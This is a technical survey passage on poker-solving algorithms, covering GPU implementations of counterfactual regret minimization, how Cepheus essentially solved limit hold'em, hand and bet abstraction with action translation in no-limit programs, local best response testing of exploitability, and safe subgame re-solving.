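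*GPU-CFR* gains further speed by using the fact that the game tree never changes between iterations. The program flattens the game into arrays once, multiplies the chance probabilities into the payoffs in advance, and processes all branches at the same depth together. It then records the whole sequence of operations so that the GPU can replay it with a single command. On eight games, including two reduced no-limit subgames, it was 30 to 80 times as fast as Kim and Sandholm's solver on the same GPU. On the four largest games, it was 14 to 258 times as fast as LiteEFG, a fast CPU library that runs on a single thread.

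Li and Huang call their solver the first GPU solver to beat efficient CPU programs. But in Li and Huang's own timings, Kim and Sandholm's solver also beats the CPU program LiteEFG on four of the eight games.

The advantage disappeared on a more realistic problem, a river endgame from Libratus with every possible hand and 36 million states. GPU-CFR took 13.9 seconds to run 1,000 iterations, and Kim and Sandholm's solver took 11.8. LiteEFG took 46 minutes to run 200 iterations, but it got about as close to equilibrium as GPU-CFR did in 1,000. Speed per iteration therefore only partly measures how fast a solver reaches a good strategy.

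*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program for play under time limits that splits each iteration among five processor threads and a GPU. The program solves no-limit hold'em only to the end of the current betting round, where a neural network estimates the value of what follows. This makes it suitable for re-solving, which means computing a fresh strategy during the hand. The largest tree had about two million information sets and over a billion states. After the flop, one iteration took 47 to 54 milliseconds on a desktop machine, 3.3 to 3.4 times as fast as with one thread, which allows about 100 iterations in five seconds. On a small river subgame without the neural network, the program's strategy was about one seventh as exploitable as the one that PokerRL, an open-source poker solver, computed in the same time.

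None of these three systems has solved full-size hold'em from the first bet to the last, and Kim and Sandholm note that their method doesn't necessarily let researchers solve larger games. The obstacle is memory. GPU-CFR uses about 570 bytes per node of the game tree, so for limit hold'em it would need far more than the 523 terabytes that Johanson estimated for standard CFR.

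## How limit hold'em was solved, and what "solved" means

In January 2015, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch and Michael Johanson of the University of Alberta and Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland, announced that they had essentially solved full-size limit hold'em. Memory had also been their main obstacle. Their program, Cepheus, plays from a table of probabilities that covers every decision in the game. A perfect opponent who knew the whole table would beat Cepheus by just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average.

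### Polaris beat professionals first

The Alberta group had beaten professionals seven years earlier with a much weaker program, Polaris. In 2007, Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in four limit matches, and in 2008 an improved version played six against a team of specialists. In each match, two professionals sat in separate rooms and each played 500 hands against a copy of the program. Each professional's cards also went to the program in the other room, which cancelled some of the luck. A side needed a lead of 25 big blinds to win a match.

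Polaris won one match, lost two and tied one in 2007, then won three, lost two and tied one in 2008. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes the 2008 result as the first time a program beat professionals in a meaningful poker match. According to Card Player's *How Supercomputers Will Transform The Way We Learn Poker*, Polaris finished 195 big blinds ahead over 6,000 hands, or 32.5 mbb/hand. The average result of a pair of hands with the same cards has a standard deviation of about 1.8 bb, so 3,000 pairs have a standard error of about 33 mbb. The winning margin was about one standard error, so luck could easily have produced it.

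Johanson later re-analysed both events with an estimator that removes much more of the luck. By this estimate, Polaris was ahead in all four matches of 2007, three of them by a statistically significant margin, so it probably outplayed the professionals even though it lost to them that year. For 2008, the estimator could cover five of the six matches and put Polaris ahead in four, again with three significant results.

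Yet Bowling and colleagues put the exploitability of the 2008 version at 235 mbb/hand, nearly five times the margin a professional aims for. The specialists had not found a way to exploit this weakness.

### Three kinds of solved game

Bowling and colleagues described their result using definitions that the computer scientist Victor Allis published in 1994. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone knows its value, the result when both sides play perfectly from the start, even if nobody knows how to play that way. It is weakly solved if someone also has a practical strategy for each side that secures at least this value from the start. It is strongly solved if the strategies secure the best possible result from every legal position, including positions that can arise only after a mistake.

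Kuhn's analysis of his three-card game is a weak solution because it gives the game's value and the strategies that achieve it. A strong solution has no clear meaning in poker, where a position in the middle of a hand has no fixed value.

The definition of a weak solution also has to be adapted for poker, because the value of a poker game is an average payoff rather than a win, loss or draw as in chess. That average can be any number, and programs usually approximate it. Bowling and colleagues therefore call a game "essentially weakly solved" if a strategy has been found that is so close to equilibrium that no one could detect the difference in a lifetime of play.

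### Fitting the game onto 200 machines

Johanson recounts three earlier attempts that failed. The group first solved larger and larger simplified versions of the game, but the strategies fitted the simplifications too closely and remained exploitable in the real game. It then developed a method that finds the least exploitable strategy a simplified game can represent, but the trend suggested that exploitability would fall to 1 mbb/hand only when the simplified game was as large as the real one. Burch's method of solving the game in separate pieces saved memory but needed far too much computation. Tammelin's CFR+ made it practical to work on the whole game.

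No suit outranks another in hold'em, so swapping hearts and spades throughout a hand doesn't change how it should be played. Treating such equivalent situations as one was the first step in shrinking the game, and it reduced the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 1.38 × 10¹³. The four suits can be rearranged in 24 ways, but the reduction is slightly less than 24-fold because some hands look the same after a swap.

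Even then, the regrets and the average strategy would take up 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. The group had 200 machines, each with 32 gigabytes of memory and a one-terabyte disk, so the data would not have fitted even on all the disks together. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, explain how they compressed it:

1. Multiply each number by a scaling factor and drop the fraction, which discards precision that the result doesn't need.
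2. Sort the public cards by how many suits could still make a flush, and the private cards by how often they would win, so that similar situations are next to each other.
3. Predict each number from the ones before it and store only the error, which is usually small.

Compression reduced the regrets to about a thirteenth of their size and the average strategy to about a twenty-eighth. The regrets took up 10.9 terabytes, less than one byte per information set. CFR+ suits compressed storage because it updates the whole game in every iteration. A machine can decompress a block of data, update all of it and compress it again, whereas a sampling method would keep jumping between blocks.

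Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven scaling factors on Rhode Island hold'em, a small research game. Four rounded too coarsely for the strategy to reach 1 mbb/hand within 2,000 iterations. Larger factors avoided this problem but took more space.

The group also split the game at the end of the flop betting. There are 63 betting sequences that lead to the turn and 1,755 flops that differ by more than their suits, giving 63 × 1,755 = 110,565 subgames. One machine handled the first two rounds, and the other 199 shared the subgames. In each iteration, the first machine sent the machine handling each subgame the probability that each player would reach it with each pair of private cards. That machine returned the counterfactual value of each pair. Each player has 1,176 possible pairs, so each exchange involved at most 2,352 numbers in each direction, and the machines spent very little time on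 communication.

The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, or 900 core-years, and completed 1,579 iterations averaging 61 minutes each. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand.

The final strategy is the one from the last iteration. The group discarded the average strategy because it was more exploitable, although only the average comes with a proof of convergence. That proof would have helped little here, because for a game the size of limit hold'em and 1,579 iterations, the bound that Tammelin and colleagues prove allows an error of more than a trillion big blinds per hand. The group instead based its claim on a direct calculation of how much a best response wins against the final strategy. It checked the program for this calculation on small games and against independent results for simple hold'em strategies.

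### A lifetime of play

The standard of 1 mbb/hand comes from an imagined opponent who plays the best response to Cepheus all their life and never makes a mistake. Bowling and colleagues make these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Hands per hour | 200 |
| Hours per day | 12 |
| Days per year | 365 |
| Years | 70 |
| Standard deviation of one hand | 5 bb |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided (1.64 standard errors) |

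Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, the opponent plays 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 5 bb per hand, the standard error of the average result is 5/√61,320,000 = 0.00064 bb, or 0.64 mbb/hand. An opponent with a true advantage of 1.64 standard errors, or 1.05 mbb/hand, would still finish behind in one lifetime out of twenty. Cepheus loses slightly less than that on average to a perfect opponent, who would therefore finish behind in about 6% of lifetimes.

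Cepheus meets the standard by a small margin. At the same pace, an opponent would need about 69 million hands, or 79 years, to expose its weakness at this confidence level. If the opponent played 400 hands an hour, the threshold would fall to 0.74 mbb/hand, and Cepheus would not meet it. If the opponent kept the original hourly rate but played eight hours a day, the threshold would rise to 1.28 mbb/hand.

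The argument also assumes that the opponent looks only at the chips won. Johanson's re-analysis of the Polaris matches reduced the standard deviation from about 5 bb per hand to about 1 bb. If the same method worked as well against Cepheus, about three years of play would be enough. A computer could play the 69 million hands in two hours at 10,000 hands a second. The lifetime standard therefore describes what a person could notice from winnings alone. The figure of 0.986 doesn't depend on that standard, and most people would win less, because winning that much requires knowing the whole strategy and responding to it perfectly.

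### What the strategy shows about limit hold'em

The most secure finding is the value of the game, which gives the dealer an advantage of about 88 mbb/hand, more than the 50 that a professional hopes to win through skill. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/hand on average against any opponent, and in the other seat it holds any dealer to an average of at most 89.7. The exact value is still unknown but must lie between these bounds. The gap between them is twice Cepheus's exploitability because exploitability is averaged over the two seats.

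Players had long disagreed about whether the dealer should ever "limp", which means calling the big blind as the first action of the hand. The usual advice was to raise, because the opponent may fold at once. Cepheus almost always raises or folds, limping only 0.06% of the time and never more than 0.5% of the time with any particular hand.

Its play in the other seat was more surprising. After a raise from the dealer, Cepheus continues with more hands than most human players do, and it re-raises more often with low pairs such as threes and fours. In Preposterous Universe's *A Simple Form of Poker “Essentially” Solved* (2015), the physicist Sean Carroll concludes from the chart of these decisions that folding to a single raise is a bad idea with all but the worst cards. When Cepheus is the dealer, it almost never makes the last permitted raise before the flop, even with a pair of aces, though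 some strong players like to do so.

These habits are less certain than the dealer's advantage, because different equilibria may play the same hand differently, as they do in Kuhn poker. The rarest actions may also mean very little, because the computation stopped short of an exact solution. For example, Cepheus makes that last raise most often with a pair of twos, and even then only 0.06% of the time.

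### Why Cepheus doesn't win the most

Burch told Card Player that Cepheus plays a fixed strategy and doesn't adapt to its opponent. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How a computer program took the gambling out of poker*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved checkers, says regret minimization looks for the decision with "the best worst case". The strategy is therefore not designed to win as much as possible from a weak opponent.

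Bowling and colleagues measured how much Cepheus misses in potential winnings by playing it against the Alberta group's earlier programs. Each match in the table had a million pairs of hands, with the same cards dealt twice and the seats exchanged. The group entered competitions under the name Hyperborean, and CFR-BR 2012 was the group's closest approximation to an equilibrium before Cepheus.

| Program | Loss to a best response (mbb/hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/hand) |
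|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Cepheus won less than a tenth of the most that any strategy could have won from Hyperborean 2007. The 2009 version was the most exploitable of the five programs, yet it lost less to Cepheus than either older version did. Its makers had solved the game in separate pieces, which allowed a more detailed strategy but gave no guarantee about how much it could lose in the worst case. As in Kuhn poker, a program's results against a near-equilibrium player are a poor measure of its exploitability.

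People lost more to Cepheus than the programs did. Over two years, visitors to its website played about 3.6 million hands and lost an average of 170 mbb/hand, though most quit before finishing a single 100-hand match. Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands by their results on half of their hands, then measured their losses on the other half. This kept the same lucky hands from improving both a player's rank and measured result. The bottom fifth lost 225 mbb/hand and the top fifth lost 87. Cepheus beats ordinary players comfortably, but an expert might win more from them. The poker writer David Sklansky, quoted in Card Player, argued that a professional playing a beginner would "destroy that beginner to a greater degree" than Cepheus would.

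A strategy can also have faults that exploitability doesn't measure. Johanson points out that an exact equilibrium strategy may even fold the best possible hand if the situation arises only after the opponent has made a losing move. The opponent still gains nothing overall, as long as the fold gives them no more than the move lost. But they lose less than they would against a strategy without the fault. Stricter kinds of equilibrium rule out such faults, but in 2016 Johanson knew of no method for computing them that was as practical as counterfactual regret minimization.

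### Why the method stops at limit

Even with unlimited storage, the method would be far too slow for no-limit hold'em. The smallest no-limit game in Johanson's count has 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ information sets. If suit symmetry reduced that number by the same factor as in limit, one iteration would take the same 200 machines more than 10³³ hours.

Researchers could instead run CFR+ on a simplified no-limit game, but it loses much of its advantage there. Grouping similar hands reduces the memory needed to store a strategy, but each full pass still has to go through all the real cards. Sampling avoids the full pass, but in the Alberta group's experiments, CFR+ did worse than ordinary CFR when both used sampling.

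## Shrinking the no-limit game, and how to test what was lost

The no-limit programs of the early 2010s played from the solution to a much smaller game. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, describes the usual procedure. The programmers group similar hands and allow only a few bet sizes, then run CFR on this reduced game, called an abstraction. During play, the program matches each real situation to one in the abstraction and looks up what to do there. Ganzfried helped build two such programs at Carnegie Mellon University: Tartanian7, which won the no-limit event of the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2014, and its successor Claudico.

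### Grouping the hands

Grouping hands by strength, meaning the probability of winning at the showdown, can put very different hands together before the river. A middling pair on the flop may win about half the time whatever cards follow, while four cards to a flush will usually become either very strong or nearly worthless. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, separated such hands by averaging the square of the final strength, which gives higher scores to hands with potential. A hand that always ends with a strength of 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that ends at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability has the same average strength but scores 0.41.

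Later programs used clustering algorithms, which group hands by a measure of distance between them. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) explain in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* how they did this for Tartanian7. They first sorted the 1,755 flops that differ by more than their suits into 60 groups, using an older abstraction with 5,000 groups of flop hands. For each pair of flops, they counted how many of the 1,176 possible private hands fell into the same groups. If a group held four hands on one flop and twelve on the other, it added four to the count. If the total was s, the distance between the flops was (1,176 − s)/1,176.

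Brown and colleagues then divided the hands within each of the 60 flop groups into 500 groups for each of the last three rounds, or 30,000 groups per round. They kept all 169 distinct starting hands separate before the flop. By Johanson's count, the river has 2.43 billion combinations of private and public cards, even when those that differ only by a swap of suits are counted once. An average river group therefore contains about 81,000 combinations, and Tartanian7 plays all of them the same way if the betting has been the same.

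The abstraction also lets the program forget earlier distinctions between hands. It can treat a king with a three and a king with a four as separate hands before the flop, then merge them after a flop of king, jack and nine, when the difference hardly matters. CFR's guarantee doesn't cover games in which players forget, but programs with such abstractions have consistently done better in practice because they leave memory for more important distinctions.

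Tartanian7's abstraction had 66 billion information sets, about 1/200 of the number in limit hold'em after merging suits. Solving it took 961 processor cores 1,200 hours. One core handled the pre-flop betting, and each group of flops had 16 cores and its own memory, so the program rarely had to wait for data from another part of the supercomputer.

Slumbot, Eric Jackson's program that won the 2018 competition, belongs to the same family. According to Brown and colleagues, Jackson's published method groups flops by hand-chosen poker features. It also uses a form of CFR that samples only the cards, whereas Tartanian7's version samples the opponent's actions too. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) classes Slumbot as a static program because it relies on abstractions and computes its whole strategy in advance.

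### A bet between two allowed sizes

When each player starts with the usual 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, the dealer's first raise can be to any whole number from 200 to 20,000, which makes 19,801 choices. A common abstraction keeps only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and betting the whole stack (all-in). *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) reports that all the leading poker programs up to 2017 restricted their actions in a similar way. Claudico's makers chose its bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot up to all-in.

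A program can limit its own bets to the allowed sizes, but its opponent can bet any amount, so the program needs a translation rule that matches the opponent's bet to an allowed one. Early programs matched it to the nearest size by ratio, which puts the boundary between allowed bets A and B at √(AB).

Suppose that on the river the pot is 80 bb and each player has 160 bb left. The allowed bets are 80 and 160, so the boundary between them is at about 113. The opponent is equally likely to hold a sure winner or a sure loser, and the program holds something in between. A bluff of b into a pot of P breaks even if the program calls with probability c, where (1 − c)P = cb, or c = P/(P + b). If the program follows this formula for both allowed sizes, it calls a bet of 80 half the time and a bet of 160 a third of the time.

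If the opponent bluffs with 120, the program treats the bet as all-in and calls a third of the time, when it should call 80/200, or 40%. The bluff earns 2/3 × 80 − 1/3 × 120 = 13.3 bb, when it should earn nothing. With the winning hand, the opponent can bet 110, which the program treats as 80 and calls half the time, for an average of 80 + 110/2 = 135 bb. The opponent's average over both hands is 74.2 bb. If the program had called every bet size at the right frequency, the opponent's best result would have been 133.3 bb from going all-in with the winning hand and nothing from the bluffing hand, an average of 66.7 bb. Bad translation therefore costs the program 7.5 bb each time this situation comes up, ten times the average cost of folding a hand at the start.

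The gap between allowed bets is wider when the pot is small. With 10 bb in the pot and 195 behind, the boundary is at 44 bb, so the program would treat a bet of 40 bb, four times the pot, as pot-sized and call half the time instead of a fifth of the time.

Schnizlein and colleagues tested how much an opponent could win this way by writing a player that ignores its own cards. It calls until the flop and folds there if the program bets. Otherwise it makes the largest bet that the program will treat as pot-sized, then on the turn the smallest bet that the program will treat as all-in. The program's estimate of the pot is then far too small, so it folds too often. The player won 13.5 big blinds per hand ($27 with a $2 big blind), which is 18 times what the program would have lost by folding every hand. An opponent doesn't need to know the program's translation rule in advance, because the researchers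 also found a way to estimate it accurately within 100 hands.

### Translating at random

To fix this, Schnizlein and colleagues had the program choose at random between the two neighbouring bet sizes, favouring the nearer one. Against a program that did this, the player that ignored its cards lost $5.66 per hand. A subtler opponent, which bet more with strong hands and less with weak ones, still won $1.50 per hand, down from $5.42.

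Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, found that earlier rules, including random ones, were still highly exploitable. They proposed the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which most top programs soon adopted. With all bets measured as fractions of the pot, it treats a bet of x as the smaller size A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

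and as the larger size B otherwise. The formula follows from the calling frequencies in the example. A bet of x pots calls for a frequency of 1/(1 + x), and f(x) is the probability that makes the average of 1/(1 + A) and 1/(1 + B) come out at exactly that. For the bluff of 120 into 80, x is 1.5, A is 1 and B is 2, so f is 0.4. The program calls with probability 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4, and the bluff no longer makes a profit.

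The mapping corrects the average response to one bet, but it doesn't correct the program's record of the pot. Ganzfried describes two hands that Claudico misplayed against professionals in 2015 because that record was wrong. In one, it folded an ace and a four before the flop after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, when its record showed about 7,000. Calling required only about a one-in-four chance of winning to break even, and Claudico's hand would have won a third of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. In the other hand, the opponent raised on the flop by slightly less than the smallest allowed amount. The mapping treated the raise as a call, which had about a 3% chance of happening. Claudico then folded a strong hand on the turn with three quarters of its stack in the pot. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, reviewed the logs with Ganzfried and agreed that both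 folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico had recorded.

Adding bet sizes narrows the gaps, but it doesn't always make a strategy less exploitable. Schnizlein and colleagues calculated exact exploitability in Leduc poker. Adding a pot-sized bet to an abstraction that already allowed double-pot and all-in bets raised a best-responding opponent's winnings from 1.12 to 1.21 chips per hand, averaged over the two seats. Ganzfried and Sandholm found cases in which a program did better by including inferior actions and leaving out optimal ones.

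Programmers can also let the program choose its own bet sizes. *RL-CFR* (2024) trains a program to pick a new list of bets for each situation. In one example, a list with just a minimum bet and an all-in bet won 42 mbb/hand more than the default list, though the gains in three other examples were only 4 to 6. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses no list. Its neural network learns several bell curves over the possible bets and how often to draw from each. After training on a single GPU, it plays about as well as the latest Slumbot.

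### Playing the worst-case opponent approximately

An ordinary opponent may never find the bets that cause these losses, and the full no-limit game is too large for the exact best-response calculation that Bowling and colleagues ran on Cepheus. Johanson proposed studying abstraction in a tiny no-limit game instead. It had 20 cards, two betting rounds and stacks of 10 big blinds, and CFR could solve it in 7 gigabytes of memory. It was an open question whether crude abstractions would lead to the same kind of losses in such a small game.

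Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to test programs in the full game. Their method, called local best response (LBR), plays hands against the program with full knowledge of its strategy but looks only one action ahead:

1. At the start of the hand, give equal probability to every pair of cards the program could hold.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the program takes that action with it. Rescale the results so that they add up to one. This gives the program's exact range.
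3. When it is LBR's turn, deal out all possible remaining public cards and calculate w, the probability of beating that range at a showdown. If the pot is P and a call costs k, calling is worth wP − (1 − w)k.
4. For each bet b on top of the call, add up the probability f that the program folds. Remove the folding hands from the range and calculate the new probability of winning, w′. The bet is worth fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(k + b)].
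5. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if none is worth more than zero.

In the river example, an opponent with the losing hand has w = w′ = 0 and nothing to call. For a bet of 120 into 80, f is 2/3, so step 4 gives the same 13.3 bb as before. LBR would find this bluff without information about the translation rule, as long as 120 was among the bets it evaluated.

Steps 3 and 4 assume that nobody bets again after LBR's action, which is usually false. This makes LBR play worse than it could, but it still plays real hands by the rules, so it can't win more on average than the best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. A large win shows that the program has a serious weakness, but a small win or a loss is little evidence that it doesn't have one.

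To measure how much LBR misses, Lisý and Bowling played it against a program that calls every bet. The best response to that program waits for all the public cards and then goes all-in whenever it is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 bb per hand. LBR won only 34 bb per hand because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead, and the later cards sometimes gave its opponent the better hand. When Lisý and Bowling made LBR check or call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

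### What the test found

They then tested two of the Alberta group's Hyperborean programs and the second- and third-placed programs of the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. A fifth program, here called "exact cards", didn't group hands, but it allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets and played with stacks of 100 bb. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/hand. In tests where LBR was active only on the turn and river, it checked or called in the earlier rounds.

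| Bets open to LBR | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Exact cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 | −424 ± 37 |
| Pot and all-in | Turn and river | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 | −536 ± 87 |
| 56 sizes | All | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 | 1,607 ± 76 |
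| 56 sizes | Turn and river | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 | 2,403 ± 87 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3 bb per hand in at least one version of the test. A player who folded every hand would have lost 0.75 bb per hand.

Schmid blames these losses on translation, while Lisý and Bowling attribute more of them to the grouping of hands. For the competition programs, the second row of the table supports Lisý and Bowling's explanation. Most of LBR's winnings came from pot-sized and all-in bets, which are nearly always on such a program's own list of bet sizes, so the program rarely has to translate them. Bet sizes outside the list added a little to LBR's winnings against Hyperborean 2013 and nothing against Hyperborean 2014.

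Translation can also do great damage by itself. The exact-cards program beat LBR comfortably when LBR kept to the allowed bets, but lost 2.4 bb per hand when LBR could use 56 bet sizes. Random translation reduced the loss only to about 2 bb per hand. The programmers had to divide a fixed amount of memory between hands and bets, and neither division gave a safe strategy.

This program also shows that LBR can lose to a program that is still exploitable. An exact best response limited to pot-sized and all-in bets would have won 90 mbb/hand from it, while LBR with the same bets lost 536. Moravčík and colleagues report that LBR lost more than 350 mbb/hand to DeepStack under a variety of settings. DeepStack may be much harder to exploit than the older programs, but the researchers acknowledge that exposing its weaknesses may just require a search that looks further ahead.

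The result also depends on which bets LBR may use. Against both Hyperborean programs, LBR won less with 56 bet sizes in every round than when it could only fold or call, because it bet too much too early and made its opponent fold. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) criticizes the method for such swings and proposes training a program to find a best response instead. Other papers run several versions of LBR, such as *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, which uses three to test a neural-network player.

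### How exploitable programs won competitions

In the 2016 competition, Slumbot lost about 12 mbb/hand to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, and Act1 lost an average of 17 to the other two. The margin in every match among these three was less than 24 mbb/hand. Slumbot and Act1 lost more than a hundred times as much to LBR.

These programs could do well because most of their computer opponents, according to Ganzfried, also played fixed approximations of an equilibrium. They didn't search for each other's mistakes, and they used similar bet sizes. LBR had the program's exact range and could time and size its bets accordingly. Strong human players don't have that information, but they do look for weaknesses, and Polk considered the misjudged pots Claudico's biggest weakness.

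A change that helps a program win matches can make it easier to exploit. CFR leaves small probabilities on poor actions, so programmers often round them to zero before play. Tartanian7 always folded if its strategy gave folding a probability above 0.2. Otherwise, it chose the more likely of calling and betting, and if it bet, it used the most likely size. Against the 2013 version of Slumbot, this rounding raised its winnings from 10 ± 27 to 103 ± 21 mbb/hand, but it also made Tartanian7 more predictable. Brown and colleagues accept that such rounding can increase exploitability, but argue that opponents may have trouble taking advantage of it. Ganzfried, however, mentions a limit program that some rounding made less exploitable.

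A program's average win rate over many matches depends partly on its weakest opponents. In 2014, Tartanian7 beat all 13 opponents by an average of 479 mbb/hand. It won only 20 to 33 mbb/hand from the three closest, while three others lost so much that they would have lost less by folding every hand.

Match results and exploitability can rank programs differently, as with the limit programs that played Cepheus. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but the best version of LBR against each program won more from Slumbot (4,020 mbb/hand) than from Act1 (3,302). These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so Act1 may not be harder to exploit, but Slumbot's win is no evidence that it is closer to equilibrium.

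A match requires only the program's chosen actions, but LBR requires its action probabilities for every hand it could hold, up to 1,326 of them, each time the program acts or LBR evaluates a bet. If the program translates bets at random, the tester has to estimate these probabilities by averaging repeated queries. Testing 1,000 hands with 56 bet sizes took up to eight hours. Lisý and Bowling also needed the programmers to connect their programs to LBR. Jackson and Tim Reiff, who wrote Act1, did this, but Baby Tartanian8's makers couldn't do so in time. They had rounded its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit, so Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable but couldn't check. LBR also can't test a human player, or a program that shows only the action it takes with the cards it was dealt, because neither provides the required probabilities.

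## Recomputing the strategy during play

The competition programs that lost heavily to LBR had all fixed their strategies before play began, using a smaller game with fewer hands and bets. A program can instead compute a new strategy during the hand, for the actual cards on the table and size of the bet. Programs for chess and Go have long worked this way. In poker, however, recomputing one part of a strategy can make the whole easier to exploit. DeepStack and Libratus, which beat professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2016 and 2017, both used methods that limit this risk.

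### Why looking ahead is not enough

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a modified game of rock-paper-scissors to explain why a chess program's way of looking ahead fails when information is hidden. In this version, a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The best strategy for both players is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three choices have an expected value of zero. A program that looks one move ahead therefore calculates the same value for the right mixture as for playing rock every time, even though an opponent could easily beat a player who always chose rock.

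The value of a choice depends on how often the player makes it. In poker, that value depends on both players' ranges, and the opponent can change their own range by playing differently earlier in the hand.

### A coin toss that cannot be solved in parts

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game small enough to work out by hand. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. The first player can sell the coin, which on average earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise the first player plays on, and the second player either guesses how the coin landed or forfeits. The second player wins $1 from the first for a correct guess and loses $1 to the first for a wrong guess or a forfeit.

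The part of the game after the first player plays on is a subgame. In it, the second player should guess heads only 25% of the time, even though the subgame looks symmetrical. Playing on with heads then earns the first player 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50, and playing on with tails loses $0.50. Both results match the selling prices, so the first player averages zero. If the selling prices were swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, although the subgame would be unchanged.

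Now suppose the second player starts with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. Under this strategy, the second player guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. The blueprint also includes a prediction that the first player will play on 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. When the first player plays on, the second player wants to improve on the blueprint's guessing strategy.

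The obvious method, called unsafe subgame solving, assumes that the first player's range is the one the blueprint predicts. Under the blueprint, the coin is heads in 60% of the cases in which the first player plays on, so the method has the second player always guess heads. It is unsafe because the first player can respond by selling whenever the coin is heads and playing on whenever it is tails. The first player then averages $0.75, compared with $0.50 for the best response to the blueprint.

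Neil Burch and colleagues published a safe method, called resolving, in 2014. It adds a choice at the start of the subgame:

1. For each side of the coin, calculate what the first player could earn by playing on against the blueprint. This is $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails.
2. Deal the first player heads or tails with the original odds, ignoring any prediction about when they would play on.
3. Let the first player either enter the subgame or take the amount from step 1.
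4. Solve this enlarged game, and use only the second player's strategy from it.

If the second player always guessed heads, the first player would enter with tails and earn $1 instead of $0.50, so that strategy is no longer a solution. The second player can keep both amounts from rising by guessing heads between 1/2 and 3/4 of the time. But the blueprint also meets this condition, so resolving may return it unchanged, including its pointless forfeits.

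A later method called Maxmargin tries to improve the strategy by maximizing the smallest reduction in the first player's earnings across all the hands they could hold. In this game, it guesses heads 5/8 of the time, which lowers the first player's earnings by $0.25 for either side of the coin.

Brown and Sandholm's addition, reach subgame solving, accounts for what the first player gave up by playing on. With heads, playing on against the blueprint earns $0, while selling would have earned $0.50. The second player can therefore let the value of playing on with heads rise by up to $0.50 without making it better than selling. In poker, the same reasoning applies to a seven and a two of different suits, the worst starting hand. A program needn't guard against that hand in a later betting round, because the opponent should have folded it at the start.

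| Second player's method | How often it guesses heads | First player earns by playing on with heads | First player earns by playing on with tails | First player's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | always | −$1 | $1 | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | −$0.25 | $0.25 | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with the reach allowance | 1/2 | $0 | $0 | $0.25 |
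| Optimal play | 1/4 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

The allowance is a total for all the subgames that the opponent's action could lead to. If a program used the full amount in each one, its combined concessions could exceed what the opponent gave up.

Unsafe solving isn't always worse in practice. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) compared the methods on three reduced forms of hold'em that were small enough for exact calculations. They recomputed the strategy once, at the start of the last betting round. The table gives exploitability in mbb/hand.

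| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

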